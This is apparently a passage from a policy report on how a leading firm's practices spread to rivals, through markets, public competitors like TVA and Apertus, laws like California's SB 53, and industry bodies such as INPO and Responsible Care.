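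### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Franklin Roosevelt wanted public power to serve as a yardstick for private electricity rates. He created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933. According to *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024), he saw it as a way to electrify the Southeast and as a model for countering the "power trust" that dominated the industry.

In September 1933 TVA announced a household rate of 3 cents a kilowatt-hour for the first 50 used each month, and less after that. American households were paying about 5.5 cents on average. The main private companies in the area, which belonged to the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, soon made large rate cuts too.

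Rates were falling in the rest of the country too, so TVA can't explain the whole decline. But the companies near it had an extra reason to cut rates. A town unhappy with its supplier could build its own lines, often with federal loans and grants, and buy its power from TVA. The companies probably feared losing these towns more than an unflattering comparison.

Wendell Willkie, the president of Commonwealth & Southern, argued that the comparison was unfair because taxpayers paid part of TVA's costs. TVA had cheap government capital and paid no federal income tax. Its dams also controlled floods and made the river navigable, so TVA assigned only part of the dams' cost to electricity.

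These differences could matter a great deal. Suppose a dam costs $100 million and produces a billion kilowatt-hours a year. A private owner who pays 6% a year for capital needs 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover it. A public owner who pays 3%, and assigns half the dam's cost to flood control and shipping, needs only 0.15 cents. Both figures are legitimate, since flood control is worth paying for and somebody has to decide how much of the cost to assign to it. But a private company can't match the lower figure by becoming more efficient, so the gap doesn't show that the company is wasteful.

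In Shleifer's terms, both sides could see the differences but couldn't agree on how to adjust for them. The comparison was still unsettled in 1975, when a senator from Tennessee had federal auditors examine it for GAO's *Information On Selected Aspects Of The Power Operations*.

By then there were few private utilities left in the valley to compare with TVA. Commonwealth & Southern had sold its Tennessee company to TVA and local public distributors in 1939. Neuburger writes that TVA supplanted the private utilities and became a monopoly itself, and the Tennessee Comptroller (2000) found that it had nearly total control of the state's electricity supply. TVA did bring affordable power to farms, but it could no longer put competitive pressure on the private suppliers it had replaced.

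### The race to read the genome

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, was a public effort to work out the full sequence of human DNA. In 1996 the heads of its largest labs met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence data on an open website within 24 hours. The previous American policy had allowed six months. The new standard had some force within the project because a lab that broke it could expect that to count against its next grant application.

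The public Human Genome Project had no authority over Celera, a company that the scientist Craig Venter formed in May 1998 to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project changed its conduct first. It moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft early, having previously aimed for a near-perfect sequence. Many observers attributed this to Celera's arrival. The two sides published their drafts in February 2001, and Celera had used the public data to assemble its own. The public project's openness had therefore helped its rival, just as an AI lab would help its rivals if it were the only one to publish its research.

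Celera did not adopt the 24-hour rule. Anyone could view its draft online or order a free DVD, and academics could use the data in published research, but nobody could redistribute it. Companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per lab.

These customers knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Venter said of three drug companies that signed up, "They didn't want to wait for it." Celera was selling a head start of about two years, and the public project prevented it from selling a longer one. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001 and later became a healthcare company. In 2005 it ended its database subscriptions and gave its data to GenBank, the public archive. The restrictions had lost most of their commercial value by then, so the release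 is little evidence that Celera had come to favor openness.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%. Williams studied 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that Celera had sequenced before the public project did. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

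The restrictions don't explain all of that gap. The public project had deliberately targeted some genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to 20–30%.

She then followed individual genes over time and found that research on a gene increased in the first year after it entered the public domain, and stayed higher. Finally, she compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier research on a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Yearly publications on the two groups soon converged, but scientists continued to know less about the genes restricted for longer. The results are consistent with each extra year of restriction causing the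 loss of a year of research that is never made up.

This is unusually good evidence that secrecy harms people outside the firm, even when it is brief and everyone knows when it will end. The evidence doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera because, as Williams points out, if Celera's entry made the public project finish sooner, all the research that depended on the genome could have started earlier.

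### Apertus and other fully open models

The Swiss model Apertus is the best-known attempt to do something similar with AI. The Swiss Confederation funded it, according to *Apertus* (2025), an announcement from USI, a university in Lugano. Many companies release a model's weights for anyone to download but say little about how they made the model. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, released the weights along with the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the training data, saved copies of the model from different stages of training, and their tests. They also described designs they had dropped.

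The Swiss team also restricted its training data. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers to stay away, and the team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to text that others had collected years earlier. It also trained the model in a way that makes it much less likely to repeat its sources word for word. The team's safety tests are less useful as an example to the leading labs, because developers whose model is this far behind have less reason to test for the most dangerous capabilities.

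A few other models are as open. The table gives some of the scores that Hernández-Cano and colleagues published. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and Global-MMLU is a multilingual version. The number in each model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Developer | What is open | MMLU | Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | Everything | 69.6% | 62.7% |
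| OLMo 2 32B | Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit | Everything | 77.9% | 61.3% |
| EuroLLM 22B | European research consortium | Everything | 65.3% | 56.9% |
| Salamandra 7B | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | Everything | 52.4% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | Weights | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | Weights | 86.6% | 77.7% |

Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 were not at the frontier themselves when Apertus came out in September 2025. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates in Ibrahim (2026), *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Heise's *Apertus tested* put it among the most transparent models but not among the most capable.

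Version 1.5 of Apertus, from July 2026, narrowed the gap. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* tested the model on only 20 questions and rated 15 of its answers as good, compared with 19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not yet used Apertus in work for clients.

### Has any company followed?

Ibrahim reports more than four million downloads of Apertus in its first year, at least 70 outside deployments and over 100 derived models. AI Singapore chose it as a base for one of its models because researchers could find out exactly what data had gone into it. But no company in her account opened up its own models because of Apertus.

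The transparency index can't yet show whether Apertus has influenced other developers, because companies wrote their reports for the latest edition before Apertus came out. Clear evidence of influence would be a company that copied one of Apertus's unusual features, such as applying new opt-outs to old data, and gave Apertus as the reason.

Apertus's developers aren't trying to put the leading labs under that sort of pressure. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It is meant as a foundation on which others can build. This fits the economic models in which public and private firms specialise. An organisation that needs to know what data a model was trained on can use Apertus, and OpenAI loses very little business as a result.

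### Can a lab that is behind set a standard?

A company could fairly object that the Swiss team, even more than IBM, has too little to lose from disclosure to set a standard for anyone else. It has no sales to protect and no lead that rivals could close by copying its work. It also doesn't have to prevent misuse by hundreds of millions of users, some of whom would study its safeguards to get around them.

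Apertus still shows what a lab can disclose, and it gives a rough idea of the effort and cost involved. It is a counterexample to any company's claim that nobody could document 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data or honour opt-outs at that scale. SATW's *Compliant by design* reports that training took several months on more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and that the electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs.

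How much openness itself lowers a model's performance is harder to work out. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that a truly open developer is unlikely to be able to use some data, and that this affects performance. Artificialy's head of deep learning thinks the resulting loss of quality is slight. We can't tell from Apertus's low scores, because its developers also had less computing power than the big companies and skipped a kind of extra training that improves maths and coding. OLMo 2 is equally open and less than half the size, yet it scored 8 points higher on MMLU, so much of Apertus's gap must have causes other than openness.

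Pointing to Apertus answers a company that says disclosure is impossible, but not one that says disclosure would help its competitors, because disclosure has never put Apertus at that disadvantage. The strength of the second objection depends on what a lab discloses. Details of training methods could reveal a great deal about how to build a stronger model, but a policy on opt-outs reveals little, so on opt-outs the Swiss example is a reasonable standard for Google too.

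A government could answer the objection by funding a lab near the frontier, but this would cost vastly more than Apertus, which already uses a large and disputed share of Switzerland's public computing. In a close race, the lab might also cut its safety testing. Competition from Celera had a similar effect on the Human Genome Project, which kept its rule on openness but sped up and accepted a rougher first version of the genome.

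Apertus has a better chance of influencing companies in narrow markets where it is already competitive. Artificialy often prefers it for translation between Switzerland's national languages, and the canton of Ticino has chosen it to translate administrative documents, including those of its migration office. A private company that wanted Ticino's business would compete with a product whose data sources are public, and the canton could reasonably ask the company for the same information.

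## When a leader's practice becomes law

The canton of Ticino can set terms only for companies that want its business, but a legislature can set them for every lab that operates in its territory, including those that don't want to follow a careful rival's example. Legislators may copy a leader's voluntary practice into law once the leader has shown that a company can do it and stay in business. The leader may also lobby for the law, because keeping a standard alone puts it at a greater disadvantage than following a rule that also binds its rivals.

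### What a shared rule is worth to the leader

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to make, the price is 100 minus their combined output, and each unit costs 10 to make. If each firm maximizes its profit given the other's output, both produce 30 units, the price is 40, and each makes a profit of 900.

The leader then adopts a safety standard that adds 5 to the cost of every unit, and customers pay nothing extra for it. The leader cuts its output to about 27 units, and its rival expands to about 32. Finally, a law makes the rival meet the standard too. The rival has less practice meeting it, so it may have to spend more than the leader.

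| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 900 | 900 | 40 |
| Only the leader keeps the standard | 711 | 1,003 | 41.7 |
| A law binds both, and the rival complies at a cost of 5 | 803 | 803 | 43.3 |
| A law binds both, and the rival complies at a cost of 8 | 860 | 693 | 44.3 |

If the rival's cost is 8 per unit, the leader earns 149 more under the law than it does acting alone. About 92 of that comes from the rival having to bear the same cost as the leader, and the rest from the extra 3 per unit that the rival spends. But the leader would earn even more with no standard, so its lobbying makes sense only if it can't or won't drop the standard, perhaps because its managers believe in it or have promised it to customers. If the rival's cost is more than 10, twice the leader's, the leader earns more under the law than with no standard, and would want the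 law even if it cared nothing about safety.

Economists call this raising rivals' costs, after a 1983 article of that name by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A firm that raises a competitor's costs gains immediately because the competitor sells less, and it can gain even if its own costs rise too. By contrast, cutting prices to drive a competitor out loses money at once, and the firm may never recover it. Coal mining is a well-known example of raising rivals' costs. Large mechanised mines used less labour per ton than small ones, so a high industry-wide wage hurt them less. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1965, a small mining company accused the miners' union and the large operators of agreeing on such a wage to push small companies out.

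The rival has more reason than the leader to spend money on lobbyists, because it loses 309 when the law passes, about twice what the leader gains. Customers also pay a higher price. Whether the law is worth having depends on the harm it prevents, which the two firms' profits don't measure.

### Cars built for California

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the way strict rules in a large market can spread elsewhere. His main example was car exhaust. Los Angeles had terrible smog, and in 1966 California adopted the country's first limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from cars. The federal government set similar limits for 1968 models. Congress then barred every state except California from writing its own rules, and in 1977 it let other states adopt California's rules if they copied them exactly. In 1990 it tightened the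 national limits to roughly California's level and let California set stricter ones again. By 1994, twelve eastern states wanted California's newer rules.

Market size made this possible. Californians buy about a tenth of the new cars sold in the United States, and a carmaker that ignored the state's limits would lose all those sales. If a small state tried the same thing, companies might stop selling there. Once a carmaker has paid to design a cleaner car, it has less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere, and may even welcome it. Vogel found that German carmakers, which had learned to fit catalytic converters for the American market, were more willing to accept strict European limits than French and Italian makers of small cars. A converter added proportionally more to the price of a small car. The Germans were in the position of the leader in the table, whose cost is 5 against its rivals'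 8.

Car emissions rules also show how much it helps when a company has already done what the law requires. In 1970 Congress ordered a 90% cut in some emissions by 1975, and American carmakers protested that it was impossible. In 1972 a new Honda engine passed the government's tests for the 1975 limits. Regulators still gave the industry an extra year, since one company's success with a small engine did not prove that every carmaker could meet the deadline. In 1990 California required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 produce no emissions. By contrast, no company had an electric car it could sell in such numbers, and the state dropped the quota in 1996.

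However, the leader in Vogel's account is a government, and carmakers followed it because they had to. His evidence shows how a strict law spreads to other places, but it is of little help in judging whether a company's voluntary example can start the process.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont is a closer parallel to a lab that asks for regulation. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It looked for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely.

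In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling three senators that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely. In 1990 governments agreed to phase them out too.

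Historians disagree about DuPont's motives. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that its regulatory strategy served its commercial interests. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and DuPont could expect to do well selling more profitable substitutes. Some European negotiators suspected at the time that it had such chemicals ready. Edward Parson disputed this explanation in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). The timing doesn't fit well with a long-term plan, since DuPont had neglected its research for years and its chairman was still arguing against deep cuts after the treaty. It also makes it hard to believe that science alone changed the company's position in 1986. The 1988 decision looks much more like a response to evidence, and it fulfilled the company's 1975 promise.

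DuPont could have found the treaty bearable even without a secret substitute. If a law forces both firms in the earlier example to cut output by a quarter, each sells 22.5 units at a price of 55 and earns about 1,013 instead of 900. If they must cut output by half, each still earns 900. A legal cap on production can therefore raise competitors' profits as an illegal cartel would. Congress taxed CFCs from 1990, partly to recover such windfalls.

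The company also had good reason to insist on international limits. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while most European governments required much less of their own producers. Further American rules would have put DuPont in the second row of the table. The Montreal Protocol bound its foreign rivals too, regardless of whether DuPont wanted to protect the ozone layer or its profits.

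### What the AI laws took from the labs

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of legislators copying AI labs. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), states that the major developers have already made publishing safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers report consistently enough. The law therefore makes the practice compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

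The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer whose revenue also exceeds $500 million a year must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also summarise its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, which it can do in a system card, and send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have the same thresholds and most of the same duties. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois law phases in over 2027 and 2028.

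The European Union took a less direct route. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general models, and the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do so. Under the Code's safety chapter, companies write a framework that matches safeguards to levels of capability, the basic design Anthropic had used in 2023. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

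The table lists the main duties beside what labs were already doing. The American entries draw on a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| Duty | Earlier practice | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic's 2023 policy and those that followed | Published | Published | Published, from 2028 | Sent to the regulator |
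| Risk results with each release | System cards | Published | Published | Published | Sent to the regulator |
| Report serious incidents | No common practice | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Some outside testing | Describe any use of it | Describe any use of it | Yearly audit, from 2028 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

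These laws should spread more easily than car standards did. A carmaker could build one version for California and another for Texas, but a lab can't publish its safety framework only to Californians. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states and everywhere else.

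SB 53 also closes some of the gaps that labs used in 2025. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 a month late, which would now be illegal if the model is large enough to be covered. OpenAI could not simply declare that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because the law defines frontier models by how much computing was used to train them. Google might still be able to argue that its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. The law doesn't count it as a release when a developer gives others access mainly to develop or evaluate a model, although that is a strained description of an app open to the public.

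Another clause forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. Unravelling depends on the assumption that firms can't lie, and the threat of a fine makes that assumption a little more plausible.

### The part they did not copy

None of the three state laws sets a level of safety that a model has to meet. *SB 53* (2025), the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach" that requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without prescribing a standard. Under these laws, Meta can keep a threshold that covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google and OpenAI can keep their competitor clauses.

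SB 53 also lets a lab lower its own standard, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Because the law penalises a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework, it gives cautious lawyers a reason to write weaker commitments. The law therefore makes the followers publish roughly what the leader publishes, but it leaves every lab, including the leader, free to become less careful if it does so publicly.

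SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors, and it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. No lab had shown that it could meet all of those requirements while competing at the frontier. That may be one reason the narrower bill became law and SB 1047 did not, though Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, chiefly that the bill regulated models based on their size rather than their use.

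### Who wanted the laws

Anthropic was the only frontier lab the committee listed as a supporter of SB 53. OpenAI, Google and Meta appeared on neither side, but several technology trade groups opposed the bill or demanded changes. In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) argued that without the law, labs "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". It wanted disclosure to be mandatory so that its competitors would face the same rules. The leader in the table reasons the same way, since it does better when its rival must disclose too.

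Anthropic had been less supportive of SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that the company had mixed feelings about the bill because precise tests would be too rigid and would soon go out of date. That may well be true, but Anthropic gave its full support to the bill that wrote its existing practices into law and not to the one that would have changed them.

Opponents of SB 53 won substantial concessions before it passed. Legislators removed the requirement for independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also made developers' assessments of models used only internally confidential.

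New York's law changed in a similar way. The legislature passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it too vague and negotiated changes that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the result, and IAPP reports that both liked having similar laws in two large states. But a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced plans to campaign against the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

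Copying California therefore made New York's law weaker as well as more like California's. The California effect can weaken a stricter state's rules when companies and governors value a single set of rules.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, a bill that Fortune (2026) described as protecting developers from liability even if their models helped to kill 100 or more people. Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, later called the company's blanket support an oversight and said it had never favoured the liability shield, according to askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a repost of a WIRED article. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, which Anthropic claims to have been the first lab to support. If so, OpenAI changed its position after Anthropic took one, but the embarrassing publicity over SB 3444 is at least as likely to explain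 the change.

According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, SB 315 became law in July 2026 over the objections of the trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress. The yearly audit it requires is the only large duty in the three laws that goes beyond what the labs were already doing. The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier-model safety and must see the unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the lab may have a financial interest in the other. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, might have trouble qualifying because of the two companies' joint business.

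The auditor decides whether the lab has complied with the law, including with its own framework, and doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good. TechNet, another trade group, complained that private auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. That is a reasonable worry for the first few years, since few organisations know both auditing and frontier AI. According to CNHI, amendments that Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others had asked for clarified who could be an auditor and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028.

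### Do the rules protect the big labs?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. Economists now call it regulatory capture when a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. The worked example gives some grounds for this suspicion, since a leader can gain from a rule that its rivals find harder to meet, and it will naturally describe that rule as good for the public.

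SB 53 does little to hurt start-ups. A company that hasn't trained a model with 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under it. One that has, but earns $500 million or less, only has to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Only OpenAI, Google, Meta and others of that size have to match Anthropic's practices, and they can afford to.

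The charge is stronger for labs just above the threshold, because writing a framework costs roughly the same however many customers a lab has. If full compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a lab that earns $500 million, and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its current sales. The smaller lab would notice the expense, although it would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

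Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, attacked the size threshold from the other direction. They argued that the law should apply based on how dangerous a model is, not how big its developer is. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model, and quoted the expert group Newsom appointed after his veto, which had also advised against thresholds based on the developer. They are right in principle, because a well-funded lab that sold nothing could train a very dangerous model and escape most of the law.

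DeepSeek is a poor example, though, because removing the revenue test would not have brought it under the law. It reported training V3, the basis of the model that made it famous in January 2025, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time. At the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the law's computing threshold. To cover such a model, California would have to lower the threshold a long way, and it would then regulate many more of the small companies that critics say they want to protect. Anthropic concedes that the computing threshold may miss some powerful models. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

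The small fines also limit how much anyone can gain from the law. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in its latest reported quarter. A penalty of that size barely raises rivals' costs, so it may also do little to change their behaviour. Liability for false statements and the embarrassment of a public violation probably matter more.

If capture means that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, the provisions that legislators removed are better evidence of it. California's legislators dropped the audits, the larger fines and the public reports on internal models from their bill after the industry objected. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that New York also dropped an audit requirement after months of negotiation with "heavy industry influence". The labs that argued for less regulation may therefore be the most open to the charge of using it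 for their own ends.

### Whether Congress will override the states

Under the American constitution, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Companies that dislike SB 53 and its successors have been asking Congress to pre-empt such laws since before SB 53 passed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that neither the order nor the administration's later proposals were statutes. The White House Accord doesn't replace the state laws either, because it is voluntary.

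The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold and would stop states from imposing new duties on them in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a June draft limited the override to three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah with his own frontier AI bill, told a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". On the same panel, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, said that conflicting state rules weigh most heavily on small businesses, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His point is fair for the online-safety laws he used as examples,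 but it hardly applies to frontier laws, which have nearly identical definitions and exempt small firms.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the bill is changing. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make federal law a floor, so states could keep stronger protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Three days after Trahan's outline, the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave states room to govern how people use AI while the federal government handles national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

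For a race to the top, whether the first national rule is a floor or a ceiling matters more than its details. A ceiling set now would fix the standard near what the leading labs were publishing in 2025, and another state could not add to it as Illinois added audits. A floor would let one large state keep raising the standard, but companies might then face many different rules. Congress could borrow a compromise from the car laws. Other states may choose California's limits or the national ones but can't write a third set, so a carmaker never has to design for more than two.

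But California's power over cars always depended on federal permission, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions that withdrew that permission for several of the state's newest vehicle rules. California sued. By the end of November 2026, Trahan had not released the full text of her revised bill, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

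## Industry associations: why nuclear power's worked better than the chemical industry's

Companies that don't want to wait for Congress can set a standard together through an industry association. Two American industries tried this after disasters. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Nuclear plants became far more reliable over the next two decades, probably partly because of INPO. Members of Responsible Care cut their pollution more slowly than chemical companies outside the programme.

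### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. A similar valve had stuck 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made much the same mistake, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island. The industry needed a way to learn from each plant's errors. Its executives also feared that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) *Hostages of Each Other*.

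About every two years, INPO sends a team of 15 to 20 people to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some are on loan from other companies' plants. The team watches the staff at work, compares their work with INPO's written objectives, and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The companies oversee INPO but also gave it ample authority to press any one of them to change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The NRC considers the arrangement unusual.

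INPO keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the people whose opinion a plant's chief executive cares about. Rees describes a closed meeting where INPO's president showed all the chief executives each company's latest ratings by name. Attendance is mandatory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). In the same article, Michael Morris, who then ran American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant in Michigan but knew less about its coal-fired units in Ohio.

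A bad rating also costs money. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law gives the companies a further financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute, up to a limit that has been at least $63 million per reactor since 1988.

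INPO's peer pressure is backed by the NRC's power to close a plant. In March 1987 the NRC shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, hadn't fixed the problems. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's directors that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the chairman and the president left in early 1988. Peer pressure moved the company only once the idle plant was losing it money every day.

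### How much of the improvement INPO caused

In 1980, American reactors generated about 56% of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. By 2000 they generated 88%. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which can be a sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one.

It's hard to say how much of this was INPO's doing, because every company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no outsiders to compare the members with. The NRC also tightened its own rules on training and control rooms after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some of the worst plants closed. In the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and owners who could no longer pass every cost on to customers had a new reason to avoid breakdowns. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place,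 who works for INPO, says that the companies' own teams deserve most of the credit.

INPO also missed years of corrosion at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, as did the NRC. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water.

Still, Rees's account explains how INPO could have changed what companies did, and Peach Bottom is a case where it did. This is stronger evidence than a trend alone, though it doesn't show how large the effect was.

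INPO did this without making its reports or ratings public. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see the reports that INPO shares with the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the agency to keep them confidential. Confidentiality makes plant workers more likely to tell a visiting engineer about their mistakes, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its rating. An industry's standard of practice can therefore rise without its transparency standard rising, as long as someone competent sees the evidence and can act on it.

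### Members that improved more slowly

Companies in Responsible Care promised to follow ten principles and six codes of practice, on subjects such as waste, transport and the safety of chemical processes. Each company reported on its own progress. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the programme, had close to 200 members and was also the industry's main lobbyist.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their releases of listed chemicals to the government every year. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each factory's releases with what they would expect from its size and industry. Their data run from 1987 to 1996, covering companies before and after the programme began.

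Emissions were falling across the chemical industry, but King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care had sped up the decline. After the programme started, its members improved more slowly than non-members. The companies that joined also tended to pollute more than similar companies that didn't.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. Chemical companies share a reputation, so even a company that has spent nothing on cleaning up gains when the public thinks better of the industry. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from displaying the programme's logo. The association hadn't expelled anyone for breaking the codes, and without outside inspection it would have had trouble identifying violators.

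A simple example shows why the number of members matters. Suppose a precaution costs one company $10 million and prevents $100 million in lost business, spread equally across the industry. In an industry of six companies, the one that pays gets back about $17 million, so it takes the precaution without prompting. Among 26 companies it gets back less than $4 million, and among 200 only $500,000. By this calculation, even the nuclear industry had too many companies to rely on shared reputation alone, and also needed inspections and penalties.

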